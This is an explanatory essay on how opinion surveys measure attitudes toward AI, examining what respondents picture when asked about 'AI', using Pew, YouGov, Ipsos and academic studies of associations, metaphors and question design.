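# What respondents picture when surveys ask about artificial intelligence

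## How surveys measure attitudes, and why the object of the question matters

Two 2025 polls, by the Pew Research Center and the polling firm Ipsos, seemed to disagree about how Americans view artificial intelligence (AI). The term refers to a branch of computer science and, in everyday speech, to a wide range of products and imagined machines that people associate with it. Pollsters have asked the public about AI for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 1,872 survey questions from 218 studies. Most of the database's questions to the public are about AI in general rather than a particular system or use.

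To answer a survey question about AI, respondents have to decide what "AI" stands for (its referent), usually without noticing. Two people can give opposite answers to the same question without disagreeing, if they have different referents in mind. How often this happens is an empirical question.

### Four steps from question to answer

Survey researchers commonly divide the process of answering a question into four steps. As Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues describe it in *Background Papers*, a collection that brought cognitive science to survey researchers in the 1980s, the respondent understands the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgment, and selects one of the answers offered. Errors can occur at each step. Asked about visits to a doctor in the past two weeks, one person may count back fourteen days, while another thinks of this calendar week and the last. Someone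 who gets the period right may still merge two similar visits in memory, misjudge how long ago a visit was, or leave out one they would be embarrassed to mention.

In June 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues asked 5,023 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025). Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally concerned and excited. When Pew Research Center repeated the question in June 2026, the shares were 52%, 9% and 37%.

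The noun in this question causes trouble at the first step, when respondents work out what the question means. A finer version of the model, from a 2000 book by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski, breaks understanding into smaller operations. One of them, according to the summary in Rosenfeld Media's *Survey book of the month, February 2011* (2011), is linking key terms to relevant concepts. The later steps depend on that link. A person who connects "AI" with warehouse robots will recall news about layoffs, while a person who connects it with a film service will recall last night's good suggestion. Each then forms a sensible judgment and picks the option that fits it, and the pollster adds together two answers about different things.

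Readers supply much of the meaning of what they read. In an old experiment, the psychologists Bransford and Johnson used a passage about arranging items into groups, going elsewhere if facilities are lacking, and not doing too many things at once. Each sentence is easy, but the passage makes almost no sense until readers learn that it is about laundry. A respondent asked about "AI" with no further description is in a similar position, except that he supplies a topic himself and doesn't notice that anything is missing. Tourangeau and colleagues also cite research showing that people understood "energy crisis", a term in everyday use at the time, in a wide range of ways, and that different kinds of people favoured different meanings. This second finding is more worrying for pollsters, because if old and young, or rich and poor, understand a word differently, a gap between their answers may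 reflect those different meanings rather than different attitudes.

Respondents also use the rest of the questionnaire to interpret a question. People can answer a general question about their happiness differently when it follows questions about their marriage, apparently because they infer that it covers whatever the earlier questions left out. Similarly, asking about AI right after several questions about driverless cars may lead some people to answer about those cars and others about the remaining kinds of AI.

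The four steps are an idealisation, since some people choose an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking. In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) still finds the model productive but accepts that it neglects motivation and the social side of an interview. Both matter for questions about AI, because a respondent who is in a hurry or does not want to look ignorant is unlikely to ask which AI the pollster means.

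### What it takes to measure an attitude

An attitude is a person's tendency to judge some object favourably or unfavourably. It has several parts, since a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour toward an object may not agree. Dreksler and colleagues found that 88% of survey questions about AI concern thoughts, 7% behaviour and 4% feelings. An attitude also needs an object. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave checked their scale of attitude toward the Church by comparing church members with people who did not attend, and they could safely assume that both groups knew what a church was.

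Reliability and construct validity are easy to confuse. Reliability is the degree to which a question gets the same answers when the same people are asked again and nothing has changed. Construct validity is the degree to which a question or scale measures the attribute that its users say it measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic account, defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. Anxiety is a construct, and "attitude toward AI" presumably is too.

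Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. An investigator who uses the test only to predict sweating does not need to explain the correlation. One who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition, and work out what else each would predict. High scores among patients with an anxiety diagnosis would support the anxiety interpretation, while a negligible correlation with vocational aims would count against ambition. No single coefficient is enough to decide between them. Cronbach and Meehl recommend, among other things, watching people take the test, because a low score in mathematics means something different if the student misread the questions.

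A survey question can be reliable without being valid. Ana and Ben, two invented respondents, hold identical views. Both dread robots in the workplace and like software that suggests films. When a pollster asks whether AI makes them more concerned or more excited, Ana always thinks of robots and says "concerned", while Ben always thinks of film suggestions and says "excited". They give the same answers a month later. The question is perfectly reliable, but their answers differ only because they pictured different things.

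The same thing happens in the totals. Let *p* be the share of respondents who picture robots, *r* the share of those people who express concern, and *f* the share who express concern among everyone else, all of whom picture film software. The published figure for concern is then

*C* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If everybody shares Ana and Ben's views, *r* is 1, *f* is 0, and *C* equals *p*. A headline that 60% of the public worries about AI would then mean that 60% had thought of robots. A larger sample would only estimate the 60% more precisely. In general, the pollster knows *C* but not *p*, *r* or *f*, and cannot work out any of the three without asking people what they had in mind.

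Asking several questions about AI does not by itself show what respondents have in mind. A respondent could picture robots through all ten questions of a survey and give answers that agree closely with one another. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency, meaning close agreement among the items of a test, may even lower validity. Their warning applies to the attitude scales now used for AI.

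Specialists disagree about whether validity belongs to a measure itself or to the ways its scores are interpreted and used. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets two conditions for validity, that the attribute exists and that variations in it cause the variations in the scores. The pollster's question fails as a measure of "attitude toward AI" by this standard, because Ana and Ben have the same attitudes and something else caused their answers to differ. The more widely held view attaches validity to particular interpretations and uses of a score. On this view, the same question can be valid as a measure of how people react to the word "AI" and invalid as a measure of whether they would accept robots at work. This view is more useful for reading polls because it requires anyone who quotes a figure to say what they are using it for. On either view, the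 figure can't be treated as an opinion about an unspecified "AI". Dreksler and colleagues report that researchers have done little testing of the validity or reliability of most measures in this field.

### Four things the word may call up

Even experts disagree about what counts as AI, and no short list covers it. Four kinds of system are enough to show how much it can matter which one a respondent has in mind.

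Robots are machines with bodies, from assembly-line arms to the humanoids that often represent AI in novels and films. People hope robots will relieve them of heavy, dangerous or dull work. They also fear losing that work to robots and being injured by those that are strong or armed.

Recommender systems are software that selects films, products or posts for a user based on past behaviour. They have no body or voice and run in the background, so a person can use one daily without having a name for it. People like their convenience but worry about surveillance and about companies steering what people see and buy.

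Chatbots are programs that reply in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Users hope for help with writing, study or personal problems. Because a chatbot's output looks like a person's own work or conversation, people's fears about it are more personal. They worry about false answers that sound confident, losing their skills, and chatbots becoming a substitute for company.

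"Artificial intelligence" can also mean imagined superhuman machines, which would outdo people at nearly every mental task. People know these machines from stories and public argument, so they cannot check their judgments against experience with a product. Their fears and hopes are both very large, because such a machine might escape human control or cure diseases that human researchers have not been able to cure.

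Polls record fears that seem to match each of these kinds of AI. In August 2025, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 67% expected unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. Kennedy and colleagues found that half of US adults thought AI would worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and that 61% wanted more say over how AI is used in their own lives. Because all of these questions asked about "AI", the percentages alone do not show which kind respondents had in mind. Job losses might suggest robots, loss of control superhuman machines, worse relationships chatbots, and the wish for more say recommender systems, but someone worried about jobs could also be thinking of a chatbot that replaces translators.

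### A vague word and a missing opinion

The respondents discussed so far all had opinions, though about different things. People may also answer a survey question without having an opinion, and their answers look much like those of people who have one.

The best-known evidence that people answer survey questions without having an opinion comes from Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, which studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions three times over four years in the late 1950s. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, when ten would have done so by chance. Answers from the first interview also predicted answers in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have been the better predictor. Converse proposed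 a "black and white" model in which some people's opinions never change and everyone else answers at random. The model almost perfectly fitted one question, about the roles of government and private business in fields like housing and electric power. If a share *s* of people hold steady opinions and the rest flip a coin, the rate of agreement between two interviews is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. The typical rate of thirteen in twenty then implies that about 30% of respondents held a real opinion. The answers of the rest came to be known as non-attitudes.

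Converse considered the objection that ordinary people might have well-formed beliefs organised in private ways, so that their answers looked disorderly only in the aggregate. He reasoned that each person's answers should then at least be stable over time, and they were not. Ana and Ben would pass this test. But it would misjudge a third respondent who thinks of robots in March and a chatbot in May and has firm views on both, because her answers would vary like those of someone answering at random. Repeated interviews can therefore show that some people have stable answers, but unstable answers alone do not show whether a person had no opinion or was thinking of something different each time.

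Questions about things that do not exist allow a sharper test. In the early 1980s George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about an invented Public Affairs Act, and about a third offered an opinion. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) attributes such answers largely to pressure to answer, which came from the form of the question and the way interviewers handled a "don't know". When interviewers first explicitly offered the option of having no opinion, the share giving an opinion fell to around one in ten. In a British repeat by the pollster YouGov, reported in Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, 9% wanted to repeal the imaginary act and 9% wanted to keep it.

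Opinions from people who had none before the survey can still have some structure. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, asked people in Britain about two invented bills, and 15% took a side on one and 11% on the other. Labour supporters were significantly more likely to back the "Agricultural Trade Bill", possibly because they took it to concern aid and debt in poor countries, which was then in the news. Sturgis and Smith conclude that respondents search for the likely meaning of the question and then answer in their own terms. If that is right, many people without prior opinions do not answer at random. They find a meaning for a term that has none, and they can presumably also settle on one for a term that has several, such as "artificial intelligence".

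Unlike the fictitious Public Affairs Act, AI is familiar to most people. In the 2025 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 95% of Americans had heard at least a little about it and 47% had heard a lot, so the difficulty for most people is more likely to be that "AI" could refer to too many things. Some answers may still not reflect a firm opinion. About 98% of the sample chose one of the three options on concern and excitement. When the same people were asked whether AI would improve or worsen particular human abilities, with "not sure" as an option, between 16% and 20% chose it. Those questions are harder, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with what Bishop's group found about pressure to answer. The 38% who said they were "equally concerned and excited" are also hard to interpret. They may have had mixed feelings about one system, or been content with one and afraid of another,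 and some may have wanted a polite way to avoid answering.

### The case for leaving "AI" undefined

There is a good argument against always defining "AI" in survey questions, which is that people rarely hear it defined elsewhere. Candidates promise to regulate "AI", firms sell products with "AI" on the box, and families quarrel about "AI" over dinner. A definition would clear up confusion for survey respondents that the rest of the electorate still has. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the public has shaped earlier technologies as consumers and as voters. European shoppers were reluctant to eat genetically modified food, and voters turned against nuclear power in referendums in Austria in 1978, Italy in 2011 and Switzerland in 2017. They acted on a broad name and whatever each of them associated with it, and a pollster who had first explained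 reactor types might have predicted the referendum results less well. Converse defended his own questions on similar grounds. He replied to the suggestion that he rewrite them more clearly by saying that they posed the issues as political controversy posed them, and that people's difficulty in answering was itself informative about how they understood the debate.

This argument strongly supports using the answers to predict how people will respond to the word, but not to infer what they want from any particular system. The public does not always act on AI in general, either. Zhang also describes the hundreds of British students who protested in 2020 against one algorithm, which had predicted their exam grades. Officials threw out those grades. A national figure for concern about "AI" would have given those officials little warning. Zhang considers it a central flaw of general questions that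 they leave out where and how a system is used.

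## What people say comes to mind when they hear "AI"

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults for the first type of AI that came to mind. Of these, 29% named chatbots in general or a particular brand. Robots and science fiction followed with 8%. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that this group included people who mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

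Smaller shares of respondents gave other answers. Images and videos came to mind for 7%, and generative AI and large language models (the kind of software that runs chatbots) for 6%. Another 4% answered with the internet or technology in general, 4% with a negative view of AI, and 3% with search engines. Virtual assistants, news and information, and social media had 2% each. Work, writing, medicine, customer service assistants, telemarketing and advertising, scams, and technology companies had 1% each. Driverless cars, education and AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself) each had less than half a percent. Another 16% gave answers that fitted none of these categories, and 8% gave no answer.

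Chatbots lead by a wide margin, but most people named something else or nothing. Chatbots, images and videos, generative AI and writing together make up only about 43%. Recommender systems have no category. A few mentions of them may be counted under the 2% for social media or the 16% for everything else, but this is very little for software that a large part of the population uses every day.

The wording probably affected these answers. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Questionnaire* (2026) asked people to answer "in just a few words", though those online typed into a box with no length limit. It asked for a "type of artificial intelligence", so anyone who first thought of a layoff or a billionaire had to turn that thought into a kind of technology. The 4% who gave a negative view of AI did not follow this instruction. In earlier surveys, Pew began its AI questions by explaining that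 AI is designed to learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew dropped this explanation in 2026, so the answers are more likely to reflect respondents' own ideas.

### Naming, recognising and comparing

Pew records people's first association with "AI", meaning the first technology or image they name when they hear the term. Other researchers show people a list of technologies and ask which are AI or use it, and the items people pick are their recognised examples. A few researchers ask for a metaphor instead. These results are easy to mix up because the same words appear in all of them.

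In Pew's survey, 3% of adults named search engines as the first type of AI that came to mind. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *General attitudes toward AI*, gave Americans a list of technologies, and fewer than half of those asked about AI ticked Google Search. When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked for metaphors, 9% of the answers compared AI to a search engine. People who make that comparison presumably think AI is something other than a search engine.

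A person's first association with AI shows what comes to mind most easily, but little about what else they would call AI. Asking whether specific examples are AI shows how broadly people apply the term. The two measures can give very different results. In August 2023, 4% of Americans picked autonomous vehicles as the closest match to their first association, while 69% of those in another poll that month agreed that a self-driving car is an example of AI. A metaphor shows which qualities people see in AI, but often not which system they had in mind. Someone who compares AI to a brain could be thinking of a chatbot, a chess program or a machine in a novel.

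### Robots in earlier surveys

Robots were more prominent in a British survey that predates ChatGPT. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people through a market research panel. They asked the 85% who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, and 42% described computers doing something like human thinking, such as learning or making decisions. Cave and colleagues counted this last kind of description as a plausible definition and had not expected so many.

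Around 300 people who had heard of AI did not describe it, so the plausible definitions came from only about a quarter of the full sample. Cave and colleagues also say that 25% "thought it meant robots", but this is only the share who mentioned robots. Someone could write that AI lets robots make decisions without thinking that AI means robots.

Cave and colleagues suspect that films encourage people to imagine AI with a body. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and the film they named most often was *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, with six mentions. This is weak evidence either way, because people can pick up an image from a film without remembering the film. Cave and colleagues also suggest that people who picture AI with a body may worry about robots with guns and overlook biased algorithms, which already affect people. If so, picturing a robot would influence which dangers respondents report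 as well as how many.

Describing AI to a friend is also a different task from naming the first thing that comes to mind, because people have to compose an explanation and adjust it to the listener. One respondent, a former AI researcher, began with "Depends on the friend". About 12% of the descriptions contained a hope or a fear, and 36 people didn't try to explain AI and wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

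In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) asked 1,000 US adult citizens an open question, then asked them to pick the closest match to their answer from ten types of AI. Robotic automation systems still came first with 20%, followed by text generation tools (13%), customer support chatbots (10%) and virtual personal assistants (9%). Image generation and facial recognition had 5% each. Voice recognition, autonomous vehicles and content recommendation had 4% each, and translation had 1%. Another 18% were not sure, and 6% chose "something else".

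Robots came first partly because of how YouGov drew up the list. Someone who thought of ChatGPT could have chosen either "text generation tools" or "customer support chatbots", which together received 23%. The open answers, which YouGov sorted with the help of AI, mentioned chatbots, robots and virtual assistants most often. There is some doubt about what people were asked in the open question, because YouGov's article says it was what first comes to mind, but a note in the detailed results says it was to define artificial intelligence.

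The differences between groups are easier to interpret, because everyone in the poll saw the same list. Among people aged 18 to 29, 21% chose text generation tools and 19% chose robotic automation, compared with 5% and 25% of those aged 65 and over. With only about 200 people in each group, chance could explain the difference for robotic automation, but not the larger one for text generation. Income mattered at least as much as age. Among people with family incomes below $50,000, 5% chose text generation, compared with 25% of those with $100,000 or more.

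As with "energy crisis", what people take "AI" to mean seems to depend on who they are. Older people in the same poll were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and some of that gap may come from what they pictured. That can't explain the whole gap, because older people were also less positive when YouGov asked specifically about text generation tools.

### Why recommender systems are missing

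Only 4% chose content recommendation in YouGov's poll, although it was a listed option. Perhaps other kinds of AI come to mind faster, or perhaps people don't regard recommender systems as AI. A recognition question helps to decide between these explanations because respondents don't have to think of an example.

In a survey reported in January 2019, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans which of ten technologies use AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Each person saw only one of these four terms, chosen at random and left undefined. All ten technologies use AI or machine learning (software that learns from examples). Among people shown "AI", 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants, 56% driverless cars, 55% smart speakers and 54% autonomous drones. Fewer than half ticked each of the other five, which were Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook photo tagging, Netflix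 recommendations and Amazon recommendations. Most people left out recommendations even when they saw them on the list, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

Zhang and Dafoe offer several explanations. One is that some respondents were not paying attention. Of those given the term "robotics", only 62% selected social robots and 68% selected industrial robots, although both names include the word "robots". People who rushed through the survey or took unusually long over it were also more likely to leave the question unanswered.

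By a rough calculation, inattention could explain much of why all the figures are low. If the 32% who failed to connect industrial robots with robotics weren't reading, and an equal share of the people given "AI" weren't either, then the 64% who ticked social robots came from the 68% who were reading. That means about 94% of attentive people recognised social robots as using AI. On the same assumptions, a technology ticked by just under half of the group would rise to a little over 70%. Inattention can't explain the gap between robots and search engines, because a person who isn't reading skips both.

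People may also have been unaware of how these products work. In a 2017 poll, nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI, and a service like Netflix does not show users the software that picks its suggestions.

The remaining explanation is the "AI effect", the tendency of people to stop regarding a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace. Zhang and Dafoe take the idea from Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. They point out that 85% of Americans already reported using products that contain AI, such as navigation and streaming apps, and may have found them too ordinary to call AI. The difference between this and ignorance matters for pollsters, because a short explanation of how Netflix chooses films might persuade someone who didn't know to call it AI, while someone subject to the AI effect may know quite well and still keep the term for newer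 things.

Later evidence on the AI effect is mixed. In a second poll, in August 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether each of ten technologies is an example of AI. A chatbot that immediately answers customers' questions ranked first, with 76% saying it is, followed by the self-driving car with 69%. The share was 63% for a tool that analyses medical images to help doctors diagnose diseases, and 46%, the lowest of the ten, for a wearable fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep. The gap between the medical tool and the tracker fits the theory well. YouGov described them in similar terms, but most people have never seen the medical tool at work, while fitness trackers are familiar.

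Newness does not explain why the customer chatbot had the highest score, since it was hardly exotic by 2023. Virtual assistants and smart speakers were household products when Zhang and Dafoe did their survey, and most people given the term "AI" ticked them too. All three products talk, and every technology that a majority recognised in Zhang and Dafoe's results either talks or moves by itself. The search engine, the translator and the film recommendations do neither, and they fell short of a majority. Behaving like a person or an animal may therefore matter more than being new, although the medical tool, which neither talks nor moves, still got 63%.

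None of these surveys was designed to separate the explanations. A good test would ask people how a product works before asking whether it is AI, and would follow the same products as they became common. It would also include some technologies that do not use AI. Every item on both lists used AI, so someone who said yes to everything would get a perfect score.

If the AI effect is real, general questions about AI will tend to understate how content people are with it, because people stop thinking of products as AI once they are used to them. Chatbots will be a test of the effect in the coming years. About half of US adults (49%) were using them in February 2026, and they were still the most common first association with AI, so widespread use has not yet stopped people from thinking of them as AI.

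### Metaphors for AI

Cheng and colleagues asked a less direct question because they thought people often struggle to put complicated impressions into words. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 Americans in each of twelve months through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?", and had participants complete a sentence beginning "AI is like" and give a reason. The researchers removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's and kept 11,790.

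To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each metaphor into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. A clustering program then sorted similar metaphors into 50 groups and left out about a fifth. The researchers read the groups and merged related ones until 20 remained. For example, they combined a group about stringing ideas together and another about a chef mixing ingredients into one called "synthesizer". They added each left-over metaphor to the closest of the 20 groups if it was similar enough, and about one in ten remained unassigned.

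People most often compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) or a computer (7%). Fewer compared it to a genie (4%), a child (4%), a teacher (3%), a friend (2%) or a god (1%). Only 57 people (0.5%) called it a thief, though the word is in the paper's title.

Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness they used a language model that predicts a missing word. They blanked out "AI" in the sentence and compared how probable the model found different pronouns in its place:

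*A* = log [*P*(he or she) / *P*(it)].

"He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher", so *A* is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like. To score warmth, the researchers averaged the embeddings of words that people associate with warmth and subtracted the average for words associated with coldness. This gives a direction from cold to warm, and each metaphor's score, between −1 and 1, measures how closely its embedding aligns with that direction. They scored competence the same way.

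Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. Comparisons with a teacher, friend, assistant, child, god or robot became more common, while comparisons with a computer, search engine, synthesizer or mirror became less common. The increase in robot comparisons suggests that chatbots did not simply replace robots in people's minds.

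The changes were smaller than the percentages suggest. The 34% is a relative increase, and in every month most metaphors still treated AI as a thing. Average warmth stayed close to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a 41% rise is only a few hundredths. The direction of the changes is more convincing than their size, because Cheng and colleagues asked the same question throughout, which none of the other studies of association did, and their monthly samples closely matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education.

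The scores are also only a rough measure of what participants meant. Animal metaphors score as highly human-like, presumably because English speakers readily call a dog "he". One participant compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but might suddenly bite. The method scored this as warm, though the writer was plainly uneasy. The warmth score depends heavily on word choice, and words like "dog" or "friend" can appear in warnings.

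Participants' metaphors were moderately related to their attitudes toward AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date of the survey together explained 12% of the differences in how much participants trusted AI. Adding the 20 kinds of metaphor raised this to 15%, and adding the three scores raised it to 21%. For willingness to use AI in future, the figures were 10%, 13% and 18%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more.

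People's attitudes to AI could easily shape how they picture it, rather than the reverse. Someone who already distrusts AI will look for an unflattering comparison, such as "thief", to express that distrust. Participants also wrote their metaphor before they answered the questions on trust. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the answers, since a person who has just explained why AI is like a thief is likely to still be thinking of it that way.

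### Why the figures do not form a trend

Side by side, the surveys seem to tell a neat story in which robots give way to chatbots.

| Survey | What people did | Robots | Chatbots | Recommender systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues, UK, reported 2019 | Described AI to a friend | 25% of those who answered | No figure | No figure |
| YouGov, US, August 2023 | Picked from ten types | 20% ("robotic automation systems") | 10% ("customer support chatbots") | 4% |
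| YouGov, US, March 2024 | Picked from six types | 21% | 19% | Not offered |
| Pew Research Center, US, February 2026 | Named the first type in their own words | 8% (with science fiction) | 29% | No category |

More than half of the apparent fall in robots, from 25% in the British survey to 8% in Pew's, comes from a difference in denominators. The British figure leaves out everyone who gave no description, while Pew's percentages cover the whole sample. The 156 people who mentioned robots are about 14% of all 1,078 people in the British survey. Cave and colleagues also counted every description in which robots appeared, whereas Pew's categories add up to about 100%, which suggests that each answer went into only one category. An answer like "ChatGPT and robots" would count as robots in the British survey but might count only as a chatbot in Pew's.

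Lists also remind people of things they would not have thought of and force everyone else into the nearest option. Pew's respondents had to think of the word "robot" themselves, while YouGov's only had to choose it from a list. The share answering "robot" could therefore fall from one survey to the other without anyone changing their mind.

Even figures from a single pollster can be misleading. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a poll of 1,073 adult US citizens in March of that year, 19% chose chatbots, up from 10% seven months earlier. But YouGov had changed the option from "customer support chatbots" to "chatbots", which was a much better fit for people thinking of ChatGPT. It had also cut the list from ten types to six, removing recommendation systems, autonomous vehicles, voice recognition and translation, so people who would have picked one of those had to choose something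 else. Text generation was still a separate option, with 12%. Chatbots and text generation together had 31%, well ahead of robots, but robots were still the most common single answer.

A real shift towards chatbots is still likely. The share of US adults who had heard at least a little about AI chatbots rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87% in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and a product is more likely to come to mind once people know it exists. The surveys can't show how large the shift was or when it happened. Pew first asked its question in 2026, so it can't measure a trend until it repeats the question with the same wording and categories.

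### A first association may not be what a person judges

The earlier formula for published concern uses *p*, the share of people who picture robots. If people's first association with AI is also what they have in mind when they answer polls about concern, Pew's survey suggests that *p* is 8%. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Even if that group included everyone who pictured robots, it also included about 48% of everyone else, since (0.52 − 0.08) / 0.92 is about 0.48. Robots could then explain very little of the public's concern.

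Pew measured the share of respondents who mention robots first when asked for an example, but *p* in the formula is the share who have robots in mind while they answer the question about concern. The two could differ a lot, because most people know several kinds of AI and a question can draw attention to any of them. Someone who has just typed "ChatGPT" may well think of factory robots a minute later when asked about jobs.

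Pew's survey suggests that when people estimate their own contact with AI, they think of more than the first example that comes to mind. In the survey, 36% of adults said they interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 16% used a chatbot that often. If people answered both questions consistently, at least a fifth of adults were counting something besides chatbots. They may have included the AI summaries that appear above search results, which 60% of adults said they read.

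People who use an AI product don't always think of it first when they hear "AI". Since 49% of adults used chatbots and 29% named them, at least 20% of adults, or about two in five chatbot users, named something else or gave no answer.

In the same survey, 40% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative impact on themselves. The same people answered both questions, with the same first associations, so the difference must come from something else, such as what each question led them to consider. Because the questions covered 20 years, some people presumably imagined whatever might replace current chatbots.

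Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans were about as likely to agree that AI needs careful management as to agree that robots do. Picturing a robot rather than a chatbot may make little difference to how people answer a question like that.

Some respondents may not be judging a particular system. The Britons who described AI to a friend as "scary", and the Americans who answered a question about types of AI with a complaint, seem to have had a feeling about AI before they thought of an example. If a pollster pressed them to say which AI they meant, they would probably name one, but they might have thought of it only because they were asked.

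## What respondents are judging at the moment they answer

Two 2025 polls that seem to disagree about how Americans view AI asked quite different questions. In March and April, Ipsos (2025) surveyed adults in 30 countries, including about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 74. It asked whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Among the Americans, 42% agreed and 41% disagreed. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) asked Americans about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

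People may have pictured different things when they answered, but the wordings also differ in simpler ways that could produce the contrast.

### What differs between the two questions

Ipsos asked people to weigh benefits against drawbacks, while Pew asked about their feelings. The answers can differ, just as a patient can think an operation is worth having and still dread it. Ipsos also asked the same people whether products and services using AI made them nervous, and whether they made them excited. Among the Americans, 64% said nervous and 38% said excited, even though they were evenly split on whether the benefits of these products and services outweighed the drawbacks.

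Favourable answers led unfavourable ones by 1 point on Ipsos' question about benefits, but trailed by 26 points on its questions about feelings and by 40 points in Pew's survey. About two-thirds of the 41-point difference between Ipsos' benefits question and Pew's survey therefore appears within Ipsos' own survey, where the pollster, sample and noun stayed the same. This calculation is rough because the answer options also differ, and people may not have pictured the same products each time they read the phrase.

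Ipsos let people agree both that AI made them nervous and that it made them excited. Pew made its respondents choose one of three answers, and 38% said they were equally concerned and excited. If those people had both feelings, 88% of Pew's respondents felt some concern and 48% felt some excitement, a ratio of less than two to one. Ipsos' figures of 64% nervous and 38% excited are compatible with this.

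Anyone who thought the benefits and drawbacks were about equal should have disagreed with Ipsos' statement, so the 41% who disagreed did not necessarily all think the drawbacks were greater. In August 2025, YouGov gave 1,128 US adult citizens more options and asked specifically about society. In that poll, 25% said the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, 36% said the drawbacks were greater, 20% said the two were about equal, and 19% didn't know. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which may have raised all of Ipsos' figures.

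The nouns also differ. "Products and services" suggests things people can already buy, while "increased use in daily life" describes a trend and can include AI that employers or officials use on people who did not choose it. Someone may be content with today's products and not want more of them. Ipsos' phrase is more specific, but only 44% of its American respondents said they knew which types of products and services use AI. Many of the others must have judged the benefits of products they could not have listed.

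### Asking people what they had in mind

Researchers can find out what people have in mind by cognitive interviewing, in which they take a small number of people, usually between five and thirty, through a questionnaire and study how they arrive at their answers. Behr et al. distinguish two main techniques. Participants may think aloud while they answer, or the interviewer may ask follow-up questions, known as probes. The question design centre at the US government's National Center for Health Statistics uses cognitive interviewing more often than any other method to evaluate questions, according to CDC's *Cognitive Interviewing*. Wheeler (2018) describes a study for the agency in which interviewers asked every question before going back over the answers, in sessions of about an hour.

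Cognitive interviews can reveal that people misread a question, but they include too few people to show how common the misreading is. *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing* traces a remedy to Schuman, who proposed in 1966 that interviewers put open-ended probes to a random subset of survey respondents. The paper reports an experiment with the modern version, in which respondents read the probe on a web page and type a reply. Behr and Neuert (2023) recommend using web probing to supplement cognitive interviews, not replace them. One reason to keep the interviews is that an interviewer can ask what a vague reply means.

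Pew used a probe of this kind in its 2025 survey. It asked people to rate the benefits and risks of AI for society, and 25% rated the benefits high or very high, while 57% rated the risks that way. Pew then asked half the sample for the main reason for their rating of the benefits, and the other half for the main reason for their rating of the risks. Among those who rated the risks high, 22% said AI makes people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Another 11% said it is hard to tell what is real, 11% said people will use AI for bad purposes, 9% said AI will take over, and 9% said jobs will be lost. Among those who rated the benefits high, 36% said AI makes people better at doing tasks.

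These replies explain people's ratings but seldom show which system they had in mind. A person who fears that others will stop thinking may be picturing a chatbot or a navigation app. Probes are also imperfect, since between 16% and 20% of the people who gave high ratings offered no reason. Of those who had just rated the benefits high, 5% wrote that the benefits are low. Some of them presumably misread the question or the scale, which the ratings alone would not have revealed.

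A greater difficulty is that people may make up a reason afterwards without realising it. Suppose a man disagrees with Ipsos' statement because AI strikes him as vaguely unpleasant. When an interviewer asks why, he mentions job losses, which he has heard about on the news and which would justify his answer. He may not have thought about jobs until the interviewer asked. Having people think aloud shortens the delay between answering and explaining, but talking may lead them to consider more than they otherwise would. Asking people what they have in mind before they answer could change their answer.

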